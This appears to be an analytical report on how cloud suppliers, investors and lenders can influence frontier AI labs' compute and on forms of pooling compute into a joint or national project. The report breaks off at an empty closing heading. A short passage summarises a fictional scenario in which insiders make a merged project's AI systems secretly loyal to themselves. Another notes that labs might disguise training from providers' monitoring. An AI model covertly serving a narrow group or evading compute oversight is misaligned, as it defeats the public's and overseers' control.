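Google and Amazon have a large financial stake in Anthropic but very little formal control over it. Anthropic says that its strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them. The shares generally gain votes only when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. On most other matters, a share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote, so Google and Amazon could not outvote the founders on those matters even if their shares had votes.

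The ownership caps protect Anthropic's independence less than they seem to, because each investor can waive its own cap. The investors' lack of votes protects it more.

The conditions on future funding give the suppliers some influence without any votes. If joining a pool reduced Anthropic's revenue below Google's targets, Google could defer up to $20 billion without having to object to the pool. Anthropic's share sale has weakened this threat, but the company still has very large compute bills.

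While Anthropic is paying, the lenders receive interest and have no reported say in which models the TPUs train. After a default, Broadcom would gain a say over more than a gigawatt of compute, and Google's right to take over leases could give it a similar say over the buildings.

A pool wouldn't necessarily trigger any of them. If Anthropic remained the tenant, paid on time and ran the pool's work on its own chips, the lenders' financial position would stay much the same. They would have more reason to worry if Anthropic transferred the lease to a new body with no credit history, and they would probably have to consent to the transfer.

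### Other loans, vehicles and guarantees

CoreWeave helped establish borrowing against AI chips. It announced a $2.3 billion loan in August 2023 and another of $7.5 billion in May 2024, with its Nvidia chips and customer contracts as security. Unlike AI XPV Platform, CoreWeave also runs the chips it borrows against. A lab that rents from such a company also risks having to deal with the company's creditors if it defaults, even if the lab has paid every bill on time.

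Meta used a financing vehicle for Hyperion, its data centre in Louisiana. 张 puts the deal at $27.3 billion, with Blue Owl providing private credit. Meta promised to protect the value of the asset, so investors accepted terms close to those on Meta's own bonds. Meta, the user of the data centre, gave the guarantee itself, whereas Anthropic relies on Broadcom's stronger credit.

SpaceXAI's arrangement is closer to Anthropic's. In October 2025, press reports described a $20 billion vehicle that would buy Nvidia chips for Colossus 2 and rent them to the lab for five years. Nvidia was reportedly going to invest up to $2 billion in the vehicle, which would make it a part-owner of the company buying its chips.

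Nvidia also gives guarantees. That same month, it was reportedly discussing whether to guarantee some of OpenAI's loans, and it has since guaranteed part of OpenAI's lease and power payments in Ohio. AMD reportedly guaranteed a $300 million loan to Crusoe in early 2026 so that Crusoe could buy AMD chips. That is far smaller than Broadcom's commitments, but both help a customer borrow money to buy the vendor's products.

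### Why vendors finance their customers

Broadcom wants to sell more chips than its customers can pay for upfront, and some of its largest customers now ask to lease AI racks instead of buying them. A guarantee lets Broadcom make the sale without lending the whole purchase price. Google has a similar interest, because its TPUs compete with Nvidia's chips and it owns part of Anthropic. The Financial Times compares the structure to the financing that Boeing and GE developed to sell aircraft and engines.

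Competition seems to have persuaded Broadcom to accept the risk. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, was still cautious in March 2026 about using the company's balance sheet this way, according to 张. But Nvidia was already financing customers, and Broadcom risked falling behind if it refused. The guarantee also helped attract lenders who knew little about Anthropic. Some potential investors reportedly couldn't see Anthropic's financial data before bidding.

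Critics call such arrangements circular, because a supplier's money or credit helps a customer pay that same supplier. They make labs and suppliers more dependent on each other. If Broadcom had sold the racks for cash, it would have lost future orders if Anthropic later failed. Now it could also have to pay up to $29 billion to the first vehicle's lenders and might never recover up to $42 billion of notes. The second vehicle adds to Broadcom's risk.

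Broadcom probably wouldn't lose all of that at once. Its first guarantee shrinks as Anthropic pays rent, the notes build up over time, and selling the racks would recover something. But the sums are large even for Broadcom. Broadcom (2026) reported $19.6 billion in cash and $66.7 billion of debt at the beginning of May, and $18.8 billion of cash from operations over the previous six months. The credit rating agency S&P judged that the first guarantee would slightly weaken Broadcom's credit. Broadcom's finances now depend on Anthropic's commercial success. In April Broadcom said that Anthropic's use of the capacity was also "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success".

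Amazon valued its Anthropic notes and shares at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend on Amazon's cloud. If Amazon withheld compute to win better terms on the cloud contract, its investment could lose more value than the better terms were worth. Refusing to cooperate with a pool could also lose Amazon more than it gained, if the refusal seriously damaged Anthropic.

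Suppliers still have bargaining power. A lab needs its chips every day, while a large supplier can survive a fall in the value of an investment. Amazon could also bargain over a small part of Anthropic's capacity without putting the whole company at risk. But the more a supplier has lent to a lab, guaranteed for it or invested in it, the less believable its threat to cut the lab off completely. Broadcom would have a strong financial reason to accept a pool that kept Anthropic solvent and paid the rent. A pool that reduced demand for new chips would be harder for Broadcom to support, because Broadcom took on these risks to sell more chips.

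## Can a cloud provider cut off, ration or inspect a lab's compute?

Suppliers with money at stake in a lab have reasons not to cut it off, but a lab would be safer with a contract that forbids it. Some labs have one. CoreWeave can't disconnect OpenAI on its own initiative, even if OpenAI uses the chips unlawfully. But from January 2027, SpaceX will be able to give Anthropic notice without any reason.

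### What CoreWeave promised OpenAI

CoreWeave filed a redacted copy of its May 2025 contract with OpenAI with the US securities regulator, the SEC. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* covers "bare metal" computing, in which OpenAI gets whole servers and runs its own software on them. Unless OpenAI asks it to, CoreWeave may suspend access only if:

- a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction expressly requires it;
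- a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand;
- the two companies have agreed on a planned outage;
- an event beyond CoreWeave's control, such as a war or a power failure, stops it from providing the service;
- OpenAI still hasn't paid an undisputed bill some time after a warning.

If a court or regulator orders CoreWeave to suspend OpenAI's service, CoreWeave must tell OpenAI immediately, unless the law forbids it. It must also restore the service as soon as it can. If OpenAI wants to challenge a court or police order, CoreWeave must help. OpenAI doesn't pay for the lost time unless its own breach of the contract caused the order.

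Cloud companies usually reserve the right to cut off customers who break the law or the provider's acceptable-use rules, but CoreWeave gave up that right in its contract with OpenAI. If OpenAI or its users misuse the service in these ways, CoreWeave can claim compensation for the resulting lawsuits and losses, but it can't terminate the contract for that reason. The contract doesn't list misuse as a ground for suspension either, so CoreWeave would have to wait for a court or regulator to act.

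CoreWeave can terminate the contract if OpenAI becomes insolvent or commits some other serious breach and doesn't fix it in time. Even then, it must keep the servers running for a transition period while OpenAI pays for them, and give at least two weeks' notice of the final day. CoreWeave blacked out the length of this period and the conditions that apply if OpenAI has stopped paying. Afterwards, CoreWeave can sell the servers or give them to another customer, but must subtract the proceeds from what OpenAI owes.

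OpenAI's agreements with CoreWeave are worth up to $22.4 billion, only about 3% of its disclosed commitments. Its contracts with Oracle and Microsoft may have weaker or stronger protections. Google, Amazon and Microsoft haven't published the suspension clauses in their contracts with Anthropic either.

### Two customers that lost their cloud services

The social network Parler had much less protection when Amazon cut it off in January 2021. Amazon's standard customer agreement let it suspend customers immediately if they broke the agreement or if their use could expose Amazon or others to liability. Amazon could also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice.

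After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January, Amazon told Parler that over several weeks it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence, and that Parler couldn't moderate its users adequately. Parler went offline about a day later. It sued, arguing that Amazon owed it 30 days to fix any breach, but a federal judge, Barbara Rothstein, refused to order Amazon to restore the service, noting that Parler hadn't denied breaking the agreement. The site returned with another host in mid-February, about five weeks after going offline.

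In September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, while its other work for the ministry continued. The Guardian had reported in August that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had already moved the data elsewhere within days of the first report.

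In both cases the provider decided on its own that the customer had broken its rules, and acted before any court had ruled. But neither customer accounted for much of the provider's revenue, and Parler had agreed to standard terms. A frontier lab that spends billions can negotiate for a clause like the one OpenAI got from CoreWeave.

The cases also suggest that how quickly a customer can move elsewhere matters as much as its legal rights. Moving stored recordings takes only disk space, which is easy to find, but a lab would need hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

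### Can Elon Musk take back Anthropic's chips?

When SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026, Musk wrote on X that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff and was impressed, according to the software developer and blogger Willison. But Musk added that SpaceX reserved the right "to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) called this a kill-switch clause and noted that it wasn't in the press release.

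No published contract term supports Musk's claim. Under the terms described in SpaceX's prospectus of 20 May, which Willison (2026) quotes, either company can terminate on 90 days' notice, and that right isn't tied to harm. The full agreements might include a clause that is, but SpaceX hasn't filed them. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the SEC's staff asked SpaceX in late May whether it had considered filing the agreements. SpaceX cited the 90-day exit as its reason for keeping them private.

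That same week, Musk gave a more ordinary reason for taking the chips back. He said in posts quoted in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* that SpaceX had asked for the short lease term and that "we might need it back at some point" if compute became very scarce. He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". In July he said he wouldn't sabotage Anthropic, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026).

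The companies have since postponed the right to give notice until early 2027. Under the original terms, either could have given notice from about August 2026 and left by early November. A harm clause, if there is one, would matter most before the new date, because after that SpaceX won't need a reason to end the agreement.

SpaceX could also use the exit right to raise the price. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if new data centres became harder to build, SpaceX could cancel and offer the same chips at two or three times the rent. He thought Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. Musk replied that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX would earn less if compute became plentiful and cheap, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026).

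Palihapitiya probably overstates how much SpaceX could charge. At full delivery Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, so double the rent would be $6.2 billion. Anthropic's revenue averaged $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter, according to figures Cape Fear Advisors took from Anthropic's filing. Even if that revenue keeps growing quickly, Anthropic might do better at the doubled price to give up some of the chips and turn customers away, so SpaceX could more easily impose a smaller increase.

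Anthropic might end its rental of SpaceX's compute before SpaceX does. After reports that this could happen around mid-2027, Musk said SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite to happen, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

| Reason for cutting off | Amazon's standard terms, 2021 | CoreWeave and OpenAI, 2025 | SpaceX and Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
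| Unlawful or harmful use | Immediate suspension | Compensation only | Musk claims a right; no published term |
| Unpaid bills | Suspension | Suspension after a warning and time to pay | Not published |
| No reason given | 30 days' notice | No such right in the published text | 90 days' notice, from January and March 2027 |

### Rationing

A provider can limit a lab's compute without disconnecting anything, by delivering new capacity late, giving its own products priority or declining to sell more.

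Contracts can protect capacity that is already running. CoreWeave promised OpenAI "exclusive use" of a specified amount and type of computing, so it couldn't lawfully lend those chips to a better-paying customer, even for a week. It also needs OpenAI's written consent for any replacement that would change the agreed specifications.

Capacity that a supplier hasn't yet delivered is less secure. Anthropic warns investors that its contracted compute "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if suppliers or their partners can't raise money, Cape Fear Advisors reports. The neocloud Lambda missed a deadline to secure a lease, which allows Anthropic to end a $34.9 billion contract, according to the technology analyst Patience. Up to $44.6 billion of capacity from Nscale, another neocloud, depends on financing that Nscale hasn't found.

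These suppliers are struggling to build compute, not withholding it to gain an advantage, and lenders have become more cautious. Patience notes that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield around 15%, and that Nvidia now promises support to neoclouds only when they have their own financing and working capacity. The shortfall still hurts the lab and leaves it more dependent on the hyperscalers, which can pay for construction themselves.

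Providers sometimes put their own products first. In January 2026 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that Azure would have grown faster if it had received all the GPUs Microsoft had recently installed. Microsoft had kept some for products such as its Copilot assistants and for its own research. This doesn't show that Microsoft broke any promise to OpenAI, since a provider can meet every contract and still reserve its spare chips for itself. But a lab needs spare chips when demand exceeds its forecast.

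For now, SpaceX seems to be putting rival labs that rent its compute ahead of its own lab. It makes more than half its money renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Musk has warned engineers that wasting GPUs is a firing offence, and has sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, SpaceX's image and video generator.

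Customers notice when a lab is short of compute. Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude, Anthropic's model, said limits had slowed or blocked their work in the past 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. The survey counted subscription usage allowances as well as rate limits and capacity caps, so it doesn't measure how much suppliers were to blame. Anthropic's customer base may have grown faster than any supplier could build.

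The clearest dispute on record came in 2024, when OpenAI complained of a shortage of computing power while Microsoft was still its exclusive supplier. Microsoft could constrain OpenAI without cutting off any chips.

### What can a provider see?

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use compute providers to help enforce AI rules, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. Providers would secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify some of what customers do, and restrict access for those who break the rules. They already have most of the information the proposal relies on.

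A provider knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer has and for how long. From this it can estimate how much computing a training run uses. Suppose a lab runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and the lab achieves 40% of that peak:

100,000 × 90 × 86,400 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 40% ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

The provider might not know the 40% figure. If it knew only that the figure was between 20% and 60%, the total would be between 1.6 and 4.7 × 10²⁶. Both results are above 10²⁶, the threshold for reporting a training run under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A rough estimate can therefore be enough to tell whether a training run exceeds a threshold.

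A provider can also often tell whether chips are being used for training or inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data in a regular rhythm for weeks. Inference needs less communication between distant machines and usually rises and falls with user demand. Heim and colleagues think that providers could probably distinguish the two without reading customer data, although a customer might try to disguise its work.

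Power use can also help reveal a large training run. The chips tend to calculate in unison and then wait for data in unison, so the site's electricity use swings up and down. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes these swings as a danger to the power grid and proposes smoothing them with software, chip features and batteries. Smoothing might also make training harder to recognise from outside.

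Telling training from inference has probably become harder since 2024. Labs now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from their scores. Producing those answers is inference, so the same project can look like training on some machines and inference on others.

Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider can't verify more detailed facts without access to the customer's code and data. For example, it can't tell what data a lab trained on or whether the lab ran a particular safety test. If rival labs agreed not to train a certain kind of model, a provider could report that a very large run had happened but not what the model had learned.

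Using several suppliers also means that each one sees only part of a lab's compute use. Amazon might see a training run on Trainium chips, while Google sees only inference. Someone would have to combine the suppliers' records to work out the lab's total compute.

Contracts limit what a provider may look at. CoreWeave may collect statistics such as uptime, error rates and capacity in use, but only in connection with its own service, and not in enough detail to reveal OpenAI's data. It may read the data itself only if the law requires it, and it must warn OpenAI first. A provider can still learn about a customer's activity from its own records. Microsoft said that in investigating the Israeli unit it had reviewed its own business records, not the customer's content, and had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including details of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands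 and of AI services.

Encryption can add technical protection for data on a disk or in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt data before it can calculate with it. Confidential computing protects data during the calculation. The hardware isolates the customer's work from the provider's software and produces a signed report of what is running. The customer checks this report before releasing the keys to its data. The H100 was Nvidia's first GPU with this feature.

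*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) found that confidential computing slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%, mainly because of the extra work of moving data to and from the GPU. The paper tested inference, so it doesn't show how much the feature would slow training across many thousands of chips.

Even perfect encryption would hide only the contents. The provider would still know the size of the bill, the number of chips and how much electricity they use, and it could still switch them off. Encryption could also help with inspection, because a lab could use the signed reports to prove that it ran a particular program without revealing its model. Heim and colleagues say this needs more research.

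### What competition authorities found

US and UK competition authorities have studied whether cloud companies gain influence over labs by investing in them and supplying their compute. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, based on confidential documents from Microsoft and OpenAI, and from Amazon, Google and Anthropic.

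The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares in the labs' revenue or equity and, in some cases, consultation rights, some control, or exclusivity. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get compute, make it costlier for a lab to change supplier, and give the cloud company sensitive technical and business information that its competitors lack.

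This is good evidence that suppliers can learn more about a lab than they could from their servers alone, since an investor and development partner also hears about the lab's plans. But the study didn't find that anyone had broken the law, and some of it is out of date. Microsoft has since given up its exclusive rights over OpenAI, and Anthropic has added several suppliers.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether each partnership amounted to a merger it could investigate. One test is whether an investor has "material influence" over a company's policy, which is a lower threshold than control.

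| Partnership | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | No merger to review, September 2024 | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined UK market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | No merger to review, November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | No merger to review, March 2025 | Microsoft had material influence from 2019, but had not moved up to control |

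These decisions don't show that the suppliers lack influence. The CMA didn't need to decide whether Amazon had it. It found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, and examined compute as one source of that influence. Microsoft's role in supplying OpenAI weakened during the inquiry, when it gave up exclusivity in January 2025, and the CMA took this into account. The CMA also said that its decision wasn't a clean bill of health for the partnership.

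The Google decision is the best official evidence that a lab can rent computing power from a large investor and remain independent. But it is two years old, and Anthropic has since promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion.

### The labs' bargaining power

The labs have a strong reply to this, because they employ the staff who know how to build the models and hold the rights to the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A supplier owns chips, but it can't lawfully use them to sell a lab's next model without that lab's permission.

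Weights are also easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1 terabyte at one byte each, and a 100-gigabit connection can copy that in under two minutes. A lab that keeps copies with several suppliers would therefore lose very little work if one of them cut it off, though it would lose capacity and might have to restart a training run from the last saved copy.

Suppliers that cut off a lab would lose a great deal of business. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts. Oracle's backlog was $523 billion at the end of November 2025, and its reported $300 billion contract with OpenAI would be well over half of that. In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX received $5.0 billion, or 34.5% of its revenue, from an unnamed customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

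Google's position is less clear. In May, a reported $200 billion commitment from Anthropic made up more than 40% of Google Cloud's backlog, according to Ojha's *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun*. That would put the backlog at just under $500 billion, but Anthropic's later filing gives a minimum commitment of $121.3 billion, which would be about a quarter of that backlog. Anthropic's share of Amazon's backlog is about 19%.

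Backlogs matter because suppliers have borrowed money and built data centers in expectation of the revenue. If Oracle cut off OpenAI, Oracle would still owe rent in Abilene for years. If Amazon cut off Anthropic, it would need another customer that could use more than a million Trainium2 chips, and few companies have the software to do so.

Labs also reduce their risk by buying from several suppliers. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks this gives Anthropic more room for error than smaller labs have, though he cautions that contracted capacity may still lack power and permits.

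Anthropic depends on its cloud providers for sales as well as chips. They brought in 48% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). That is about $16 billion, based on the quarterly revenues in Anthropic's filing. In a serious dispute with Amazon or Google, Anthropic could therefore lose customers even if it found replacement chips.

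### Which of these powers matter most?

A sudden cut-off is the least likely of the three. CoreWeave has almost no right to do it, and the largest suppliers would damage their own finances by doing so. The main exception is SpaceX, which will soon be able to end Anthropic's contract with 90 days' notice. Anthropic usually needs 12 to 18 months to arrange new capacity, so it probably couldn't replace all the chips in time. But SpaceX would have to replace its largest known tenant. SpaceX had about 1.7 gigawatts running at the end of September, and Musk hopes to add around 10 more in 2027, as 凤凰网 reported. It may therefore soon need more tenants.

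The balance of power between a supplier and a lab depends on how scarce compute is. In a shortage, the supplier can find a new customer for good chips within weeks, so a large backlog protects the lab much less. In a glut, the supplier needs the lab more than the lab needs any one supplier.

Suppliers can measure how much work a lab runs on their machines and when, which may help them as competitors, but they can't normally see the model. This could be useful for a pool, because suppliers could meter each member's compute without learning its secrets.

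Labs have most reason to worry about rationing, because a supplier can do it without breaking a contract. OpenAI's capacity, measured in gigawatts, roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. A lab growing at that rate would have only a third of its planned capacity after a year without new deliveries. If Google or Microsoft disliked a pool, it could honour its existing agreements but decline to sell the members more.

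## What forms could pooling take, and how much compute would each capture?

How easily a supplier can obstruct a pool it dislikes depends on whether the labs keep their contracts, hand them over or let a new body buy compute, and on whether a government is involved.

### Lending, transferring, contracting and taking

In the loosest form, each lab lets a joint project use time on chips the lab already rents. The lab keeps renting and paying for the chips, and runs the project's jobs alongside its own. The project decides how to use the hours it receives, but each lab decides how many to give and can stop when its own customers need the chips.

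Labs could instead transfer their contracts to a joint body, which would become the customer of Google or Oracle, pay the bills and decide what runs. The labs would have to ask the body for compute, even to serve their own users. A supplier might also insist that a lab remain liable if the body failed to pay.

In direct contracting, the providers sign new contracts with the joint body, and the labs keep their existing ones. The body pays for its own capacity and decides how to use it. Nobody has to approve a transfer, but the labs still owe their minimum payments. If Anthropic gave up chips at Google so that the body could rent them, Google could charge both for the same chips unless it agreed to lower Anthropic's minimum.

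The tightest form of pooling is allocation by a state. A government could order providers to serve a chosen project ahead of other customers, or it could take over chips or whole data centres. The government, or the project it picks, would then decide what runs. Normally, the project would pay the provider for priority, and the government would compensate the owners of any property it took.

| Form | Who decides what runs | Who pays the suppliers |
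|---|---|---|
| Lending time | The joint project, in the hours each lab lends | Each lab, as before |
| Transferring contracts | The joint body | The joint body, perhaps with the labs still liable |
| Direct contracting | The joint body, on the capacity it buys | The joint body, while the labs still owe their own minimums |
| State allocation | The government or its chosen project | The project or the government, depending on the law |

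Ordinary rental between rivals isn't pooling. SpaceX rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic, but Anthropic alone decides which jobs to run there, and the two companies don't work on anything together.

### How rivals shared machines in 2020

Competing companies have lent computing time to a common cause before. In March 2020 the White House announced the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which it had organised with IBM and the US Department of Energy. Its members included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete in cloud computing, as well as NASA, several universities and the national laboratories.

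The consortium began with 16 systems that together had about 34,000 GPUs and could perform about 330 million billion calculations a second. By the end of the year it had 43 members, had nearly doubled its speed, and had supported around 100 projects.

Researchers applied through the online portal of XSEDE, a programme that already shared supercomputers among American universities. Expert reviewers judged each proposal's scientific merit and how much computing it needed. The consortium then matched each successful team with a member whose machine suited the work. The teams paid nothing, but the consortium expected them to publish their results.

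The consortium never held any computers, so members did not have to transfer any contracts. Each member kept its machines, ran them with its own staff and paid its own costs. A successful team joined the existing users of a particular laboratory's supercomputer or company's cloud.

This is the lending form, which would be harder for frontier labs to copy than it looks. Most members of the consortium owned the machines they lent or, like the national laboratories, ran them for the government, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would be lending chips that belong to someone else. Each project was also small enough to run on one member's system, but training a frontier model can take hundreds of thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. At its launch, the consortium had less than a tenth as many GPUs as there are chips at Abilene, and each was far slower.

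The members also gave up little by taking part. Amazon and Google weren't competing to find a drug, so a good result on one company's machine didn't hurt the other. Rival labs, by contrast, would be lending compute they could otherwise use to compete with each other.

### Does the Genesis Mission share compute in the same way?

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is the closest current equivalent. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to speed up science by combining AI with the national laboratories' supercomputers and data. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026).

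Companies contribute through the Genesis Mission Consortium, established in February 2026. In October, 11 partners promised it $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits (Wilkinson 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google are also contributing.

As in the 2020 consortium, companies in the Genesis Mission keep their hardware and offer scientists the use of it, so no supply contracts have to be transferred. The government also chooses projects by competition. In July the Department of Energy selected 278 from more than 5,000 applications, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅. Universities lead 168 of the selected projects, national laboratories 87 and companies 19.

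But credits buy a company's services rather than a share of a particular machine, and some of the $2.4 billion is for software. Wilkinson doesn't explain how researchers will get the credits, so it isn't clear whether anyone will match projects with suitable hardware, as the consortium did in 2020.

The contribution is also small by the labs' standards. Suppose that all of it went on computing, at about $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent:

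$2.4 billion ÷ ($2 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 137,000 H100-equivalents for one year

That is less than 1% of the chips working worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI's $200 million is 0.4% of its 2026 compute budget.

The government's own machines may matter more. Nvidia and Oracle are helping to build Solstice, a system for Argonne National Laboratory that will have 100,000 GPUs, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. If these are as fast as the chips at Abilene, Solstice will provide about 250,000 H100-equivalents, a little more than a third of what SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025.

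The Genesis Mission shares compute with scientists who apply for it. It doesn't combine the labs' chips to train a common model, which most proposals for a national AI project call for.

### What proposals for a national project assume

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence. The recommendation didn't settle where the chips would come from, but later work has tried to estimate how much compute such a program could use.

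The most detailed account of a merger is fictional. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows OpenBrain, an invented company that is the leading US lab. In November 2027 the president negotiates with the heads of the other labs, who accept a "soft nationalization" in return for a role in the project. He then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry, to shut down the AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%.

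The gain of 30 percentage points is plausible. At the end of 2025, the four largest US labs after OpenAI used about 28% of the world's working compute between them, and OpenAI used 11%. Merging all five would have produced 38%, short of 50%, but the scenario is set two years later. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the largest two or three companies will have 15–20% of the world's compute by the end of 2027, or 15–20 million H100-equivalents. That implies a world total of about 100 million, which would require compute to grow 2.5-fold a year, slower than its recent pace.

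The weaker assumption is that the trailing labs have compute to sell. If Anthropic were one of them, it could sell little more than its place in contracts with Google, Amazon and others. The government would also have to deal with the companies that own the chips and with those companies' lenders.

Berg and Ho's *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates how much compute a national project could gather if money and political support were plentiful. It assumes annual spending similar to the Apollo programme's at its peak, which was 0.8% of US GDP, or about $244 billion today. It also projects Nvidia's sales forward, counts the US share and assumes that a single project gets most of the chips. By the end of 2027, that project would have 27 million H100-equivalents.

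An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision. If the project used its chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of their peak speed, it could carry out a training run of:

27 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million × 40% ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations

This is close to Berg and Ho's headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹, roughly 10,000 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. (Elsewhere they give 3 × 10²⁹ for the same chips.)

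Berg and Ho's estimate of 27 million H100-equivalents now looks low. Vendors had sold about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025. If the total kept growing 3.3-fold a year, three-quarters of it would have passed 27 million by around the middle of 2026. Their 7.4-gigawatt estimate of the power needed also looks low. At the power per H100-equivalent that Epoch AI projects for Shackelford County, 27 million would need about 13 gigawatts, and at Abilene's ratio about 32. Berg and Ho seem to have scaled the power down to match the 40% utilisation, but a chip running at 40% of its peak speed can draw much more than 40% of its peak power.

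The estimate also covers far more than the labs' compute. It includes Nvidia chips used to recommend videos or serve ordinary cloud customers, so the project would have to displace those users. But it leaves out Google's TPUs, which would add to the total.

Berg and Ho also expect that consolidation without extra spending would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, bringing progress in scaling forward by about a year. By the estimates for the five labs, the gain would be slightly smaller. The labs' combined compute at the end of 2025 was 3.5 times OpenAI's, which is equivalent to nearly a year's growth at OpenAI's recent rate.

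### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI voluntarily committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" another "value-aligned", "safety-conscious" project if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

OpenAI's charter doesn't mention chips and leaves the details of assistance to "case-by-case agreements", so assistance could mean lending compute, transferring contracts or only sending researchers. It also doesn't specify who would judge whether the rival met the conditions.

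It is unclear whether the promise still stands. OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June 2026, but a newer statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), doesn't repeat the promise, as Euronews pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026). In the new statement, OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That leaves room for a joint project, but the statement doesn't commit OpenAI to stepping aside for one.

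The labs have begun to cooperate in ways other than pooling compute. In September 2026 Altman told Fortune that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and he hinted at a coordinated plan (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Three days later OpenAI revealed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). None of the three is known to have offered the others any compute.

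### Should there be one project?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for a single project in chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, "The Project". He expects China to mount a formidable effort and infiltrate the leading American labs, and thinks this will push the US government to lead a project. He also thinks private companies can't protect such a powerful technology from a determined state. A merged project could also be more careful if its lead were large enough. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain gives up its most capable model for a safer but weaker one, loses its lead over China and regains it with the compute of its former rivals.

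The main argument against a merger is that one project would concentrate too much power, which *AI 2027* also illustrates. In its scenario, a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the merged project's AI systems, which are far more capable than any person. Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe how a few insiders could make the systems secretly loyal to themselves, and they leave open whether the committee ever gives up its power. No other American lab would have enough compute to act as a check, because the competing projects would have been shut down. Altman also argues for spreading power widely instead of leaving it with a handful of companies, though his own company would lose its independence in a merger.

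Both arguments depend on the assumption that the extra compute would give the project a large lead. Some critics question the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that AI could become essential to military competition but denies that this would require the government to take over the labs and the major data centres.

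A merger also would not solve the security problem by itself. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that US data centres rely on key components from China, some of which an adversary could compromise. A national project that took over those data centres would take over the same components.

### How much each form would capture

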